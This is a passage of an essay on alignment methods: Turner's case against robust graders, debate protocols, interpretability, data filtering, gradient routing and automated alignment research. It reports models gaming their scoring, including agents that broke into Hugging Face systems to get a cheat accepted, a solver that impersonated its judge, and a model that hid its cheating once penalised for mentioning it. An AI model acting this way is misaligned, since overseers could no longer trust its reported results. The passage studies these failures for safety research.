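Turner also cites humans as evidence, since they don't seem to pursue the activation of their own reward circuits. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is acting on values that those circuits helped to form, but he is not seeking reward. Turner estimates that this is only about one bit of evidence against the plan, which halves the odds that it is the right approach. Someone who started at 50% would drop to 33%.

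### Does direct training avoid the problem?

Turner's imagined opponent first objects that attempts to understand SGD have failed too, then argues that developers who have a good grader don't need to understand SGD as well.

Turner doubts this, because getting a system to adopt the grader's objective also requires training to produce a particular internal structure. Nobody has described that structure in any detail or knows how to produce it reliably. In the training rooms, the diamond, the shiniest object and a high evaluation all occur together, so "get a high evaluation" is one more rule that fits the training data. A developer who can't predict whether the agent will walk to the sapphire also can't predict whether it will pursue the evaluation. This reply seems right, because robust grading adds a requirement and developers would still need to know what SGD instils.

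Commenters on Turner's argument replied that the same objection applies to his own proposal. Suppose a trainer mistakes convincing pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and rewards an agent for the plan that produced them. The agent may then come to value pictures of diamonds, and a very capable agent will pursue them as effectively as another would pursue high evaluations. On this view, training values in directly replaces the risk of a fooled grader with the risk of an unintended value, and it isn't obvious which risk is smaller. The commenters also pointed out that a grader with errors can still be safe if the agent it grades can't exploit them.

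Turner replied that imperfect values are less dangerous than an imperfect grader, because a system that wants high marks searches for loopholes in the marking. Someone who cares about a friend, even imperfectly, isn't looking for loopholes. Another commenter distinguished how a system makes decisions from how training led it to decide that way. Training can teach both kinds of system things nobody intended, but only the one that wants high marks also has a reason to fool its grader.

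That distinction favours Turner, provided the values developers get from direct training are close enough to the ones they wanted. The fine-tuning experiments give little reassurance that they will be. Models trained on insecure code or bad advice about cars learned far more than their training examples appeared to teach, and researchers needed further experiments to find out why.

The two sides disagree less about practice, since better grading is useful in both plans. A grader can supply rewards during training without becoming the system's goal, and even a developer who wants a system to value diamonds should avoid rewarding it for pictures of them.

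### Debate as a better grader

Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisor could not check unaided. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a weaker judge decides which is right. Each debater can attack a single flaw in the other's argument, so the judge may only have to settle one small point. In theory, a judge can answer much harder questions this way than it could alone.

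*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a major obstacle called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard ones, so that both sides know there is a flaw somewhere but the honest side can't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol in which one system breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The first system then chooses which estimate to dispute.

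For example, suppose an argument has 100 parts, one of which is false, and the estimator can't tell which. It can give each part a probability of 99%. If the parts are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37%, so the argument fails even though nobody has found the flaw. An honest argument with 100 slightly uncertain parts would fail in the same way. The protocol therefore works well only for stable arguments, roughly those whose conclusions survive small changes to the estimates. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat a false claim, but an honest prover may not be able to establish a true one.

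There has been experimental progress too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so hearing from a capable model was not enough to improve their judgments.

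An accuracy of 57.6% is still not far above a coin toss. Weighted voting among several human judges reached 65.3%. Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. In one comparison it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance. The results for AI judges matter because developers are unlikely to use human judges for most of the answers in a large training run.

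In these experiments, judges only evaluated debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used the judge's verdicts as the reward for training a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker Gemini model whose weights stayed fixed. In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and decided whether its answer was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the model first criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times, so if six votes supported the solution, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

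| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training. Without one, the solver kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in nearly every solution. Preventing this decline is more important than the gain at the peak, because developers wouldn't know when to stop training on a task without known answers.

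Debate needed its own safeguards. Without a word limit, the critic learned to write very long criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They tested only mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong. A persuasive debater may find it easier to mislead the judge in arguments about values or research plans.

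The critic also ended up behaving the same way whether its prompt asked for honest reviewing or for the strongest case against the solution. In studies of inoculation prompting, changing the training prompt greatly changed how the model behaved on other tasks. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Kenton and colleagues measured behaviour on the task that supplied the reward. A theory of SGD would need to explain why a prompt can have so little effect on behaviour in the rewarded task and so much in other tasks.

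*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of research on scalable oversight. Even if a judge can recognise a correct answer, training may not produce a system that gives one, and the system may not give correct answers when no judge is present. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues make a similar practical point in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). One way to get reliable work on tasks that people can't check is to train a system on easier tasks and rely on it to generalise. They note that this "requires us to predict generalisation behaviour", which is the problem Turner's theory was supposed to solve.

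### When models exploit their scoring

Capable models now exploit imperfect graders outside experiments designed to study the problem. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had evaluated in the same software set-up. The cheating made the model's time horizon hard to interpret. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that it was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

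Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating a more serious case, which they described in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it.

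A grader that is good enough for easy tasks can be too weak for hard ones. Suppose a grader accepts every correct solution and 10% of attempts to cheat. If the model can solve a task honestly 60% of the time, honest work earns six times as much reward as cheating. If it can solve the task only 5% of the time, cheating earns twice as much as honest work, and training will tend to reinforce cheating. Current models often cheat when honest success is impossible. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test with unsolvable coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default.

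These cases are good evidence that capable systems will find errors in graders, which is half of Turner's argument, but weaker evidence about whether high scores are the systems' goal. A model with that goal and a model that has only learned habits such as "make the tests pass" could behave identically during an evaluation. Their behavior would differ if, for example, leaving the tests failing earned a higher score. Several days of work on one scorer looks more like pursuit of a goal than a simple habit, but the goal could have been the score, completing the assignment, or something else that training had associated with both.

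To find out, investigators would need to examine how the models were trained. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to check in future whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs that strengthened it. Turner's theory would let developers predict this before a run, but even finding out afterwards would help them avoid repeating the mistake.

Researchers have trained a network to pursue a grader's approval fairly generally. In 2025 Samuel Marks and co-workers at Anthropic gave a model invented documents about the biases of reward models. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read about. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a goal.

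### Reading concepts from a trained model

Marks and co-workers used this model to test whether other people could discover its hidden objective. They told four teams that the model had a concerning objective but not what it was. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective within the time allowed. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. But none of them had to predict what training would produce.

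The main advantage of examining a network after training is that the researcher can ignore concepts the network might have learned but didn't. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and the network had been deliberately trained to have the objective. An objective that arose by accident might be harder to recognise.

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to understand. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose a concrete safety problem, use whatever method works, and measure progress on it. The same month, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious goal of understanding networks fully enough to explain their internal workings. He had recently helped train small language models in which almost all the weights were zero. For a set of simple tasks, these models'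 circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss, which makes them much easier to trace.

The pragmatic approach is more likely to help soon. A probe that catches most attempts at deception would be useful even if nobody understood the rest of the network. But the ambitious approach is closer to what grade 4 requires. A probe that worked on every tested input might still fail on a new one, and we would need some understanding of the mechanism to have reason to expect otherwise. However, the models with mostly zero weights take a lot of compute to train relative to their ability, so it is not yet clear that anyone could understand a leading model this way.

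If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, the probe becomes another grader, and SGD can lower the penalty either by reducing deception or by changing how the network represents it. OpenAI researchers saw something similar in 2025 when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it. A partial theory could help by showing which change SGD is likely to make first.

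### Filtering and adding pretraining data

Developers can also try to keep a concept from forming. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and co-workers removed documents about dangerous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models lacked much of this knowledge but performed about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the missing material. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail much sooner.

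Filtering requires less foresight than a predictive theory because developers only have to know which documents contain the knowledge, not how a network would represent it. This is feasible for specialist biology, which appears mostly in a small, recognisable part of the corpus. It is much harder for a concept that leaves traces throughout the corpus, such as the order of the months. Subliminal learning can also pass on a trait through text that no reader would think to remove.

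A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if someone puts it in the prompt. Leaving out a dangerous fact may make a model harmless in one respect, but filtering is less suited to preventing dangerous motives, because no single set of documents contains the motive to get a high score.

Adding data may do more for motives. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and co-workers added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of models that also had 6.9 billion weights. The models' rate of misaligned answers fell from 45% to 9%, and some of this effect survived later training. But the questions were about what an AI would do in a described situation, so the result may partly reflect what the models had learned to say about AI. Persona vectors or similar measurements could help check whether the documents changed the character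 the model adopts or only its answers to such questions.

The theories of data described earlier could make both methods more efficient. If theorists could predict from word counts which concepts a model would still learn without a given set of documents, developers wouldn't have to pretrain a model to find out. Theorists can nearly do this already for a few concepts, such as the months, in simple models.

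### Confining what a network learns

Gradient routing lets the network learn a concept but tries to control where. Alex Cloud, Turner and co-workers introduced the method in 2024. It multiplies the gradient for each example x by a mask m(x), which contains a number for each weight:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × m(x) × gradient of the loss on x.

Suppose developers want to keep knowledge of biology in one part of the network. For a text labelled as biology, the mask is 1 for the weights in that part and 0 for all the others, so only that part learns from the text. For other texts, the mask can be 1 everywhere. After training, the developers set the weights in the biology part to zero. If the method has worked, the network loses its knowledge of biology and keeps most of its other knowledge.

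The labels don't have to be perfect. Suppose the biology part supplies 90% of the correct output for an unlabelled biology text. The remaining error is then a tenth of its original size, and under a squared-error loss the gradient that reaches the rest of the network is also about a tenth as large. Cloud and co-workers call this effect absorption, because the chosen part absorbs knowledge from examples that nobody labelled. Data filtering lacks this protection, since a document that the filter misses trains the entire network.

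Shilov, Cloud and co-workers tested a version of this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) by training a small language model on Wikipedia and then removing its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as it did when a standard method had suppressed it after training. Their method has been tested less at the scale of commercial models, where knowledge of biology may be harder to separate from chemistry or medicine.

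Gradient routing directly applies the idea of loss as a chisel, because it controls which weights each update changes. It shows how a little knowledge of SGD can be useful without a full predictive theory. For example, developers don't need to predict which weights would store a network's knowledge of biology if they can choose those weights themselves.

Developers still need to label the concept, which raises the diamond problem again. If every training room contains a diamond that is also the shiniest object, the label "diamond room" applies to every example, and routing can't separate "diamond" from "shiniest object". Developers would need some rooms with a dull diamond or a bright sapphire. A theory that predicted how many labelled examples absorption requires would be a smaller achievement than Turner's theory, but developers could use it immediately.

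### Testing, correcting and automated researchers

Most developers rely on testing a model, training away the failures they find and testing it again. This requires little foresight, and AI systems can now do much of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, in small open models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single GPU and shared the results.

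The agents tried to improve several benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, their score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

If a method raises one benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, the share is 0.5. If it raises another from 0.6 to 0.65, the share is 0.125. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the shares, which here is 0.25. A method that left even one benchmark unimproved would score zero overall, so the agents couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

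The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement also appeared on benchmarks that the agents had never optimised. For seven of the failures, Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by measurement noise, the highest score would still overstate that method's performance by about 2.6 standard deviations. The results on benchmarks the agents had not optimised are better evidence that the gains were real.

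The agents also exploited their scoring, even though their assignment was to make other models safer. Monitors detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others built training data that imitated the benchmark. The researchers excluded these runs, but the results may still include cheating that the monitors missed.

Testing and correcting works best for failures that people can already measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose their ten failures for this reason, and they found that improvements on a single benchmark did not generalise. Turner describes another way correction can go wrong. Suppose developers test a kind AI by making it believe that someone is dying outside the laboratory, and it leaves without permission so that it can help. Penalising it for leaving would improve its test score, but may weaken its concern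 for people along with its tendency to leave.

Bowkis and colleagues worry about the larger plan of using AI systems to do most alignment research. Even if the systems aren't trying to sabotage the work, training on human approval may leave them with the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. The evidence the systems produce may also be less independent than it looks. If three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 10% if they share one mistaken assumption. Similar models trained on similar data are quite likely to share assumptions.

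Automated researchers therefore seem very promising for known failures, but much less promising for deciding whether a powerful new model is safe, where people may discover a mistake too late to correct it.

### The routes compared

None of these routes makes the others unnecessary. A developer could filter the data, use gradient routing during pretraining, train with debate and then inspect the finished model. The methods would complement each other less if they all depended on the same list of concepts. Partial knowledge of SGD would help with each of them, often well before anyone could predict a diamond concept from scratch.

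| Route | What developers must know first | When they can check it | How it fails | What partial SGD theory would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive theory | The architecture, data, task and learning rule, and a testable definition of the concept | They can make the forecast before training, but only trained networks can confirm it | The theory omits a relevant feature or mechanism | Forecasts for concepts that most networks share |
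| Robust grader as the system's goal | An evaluation whose errors the system can't exploit | Only in part, because the system may find plans that nobody tested | The system finds an error, or training instils a different goal | Whether training will instil the grader's objective or a lookalike |
| Debate and other scalable oversight | A way for a weaker judge to reward correct answers | During training, on tasks with known answers | The debaters exploit the judge, or good behaviour doesn't generalise | Which habits the judge's errors will strengthen |
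| Reading the trained model | What to look for, or how to interpret unlabelled features | At checkpoints or after training | The method misses or misnames a concept, or training hides it | Which layers and checkpoints to examine |
| Filtering or adding data | Which documents teach the concept or behaviour | After pretraining | The concept survives in other text, or a prompt supplies it | Which concepts will survive a given change to the data |
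| Gradient routing | Which examples to label and which weights should learn from them | After removing the chosen part | Knowledge leaks into other parts, or two concepts share every label | How many labels the method needs and how much will leak |
| Testing and correcting | Which failures to measure | After each round of training | The model passes for the wrong reason, or nobody tests for the failure | Which other behaviours a correction will change |
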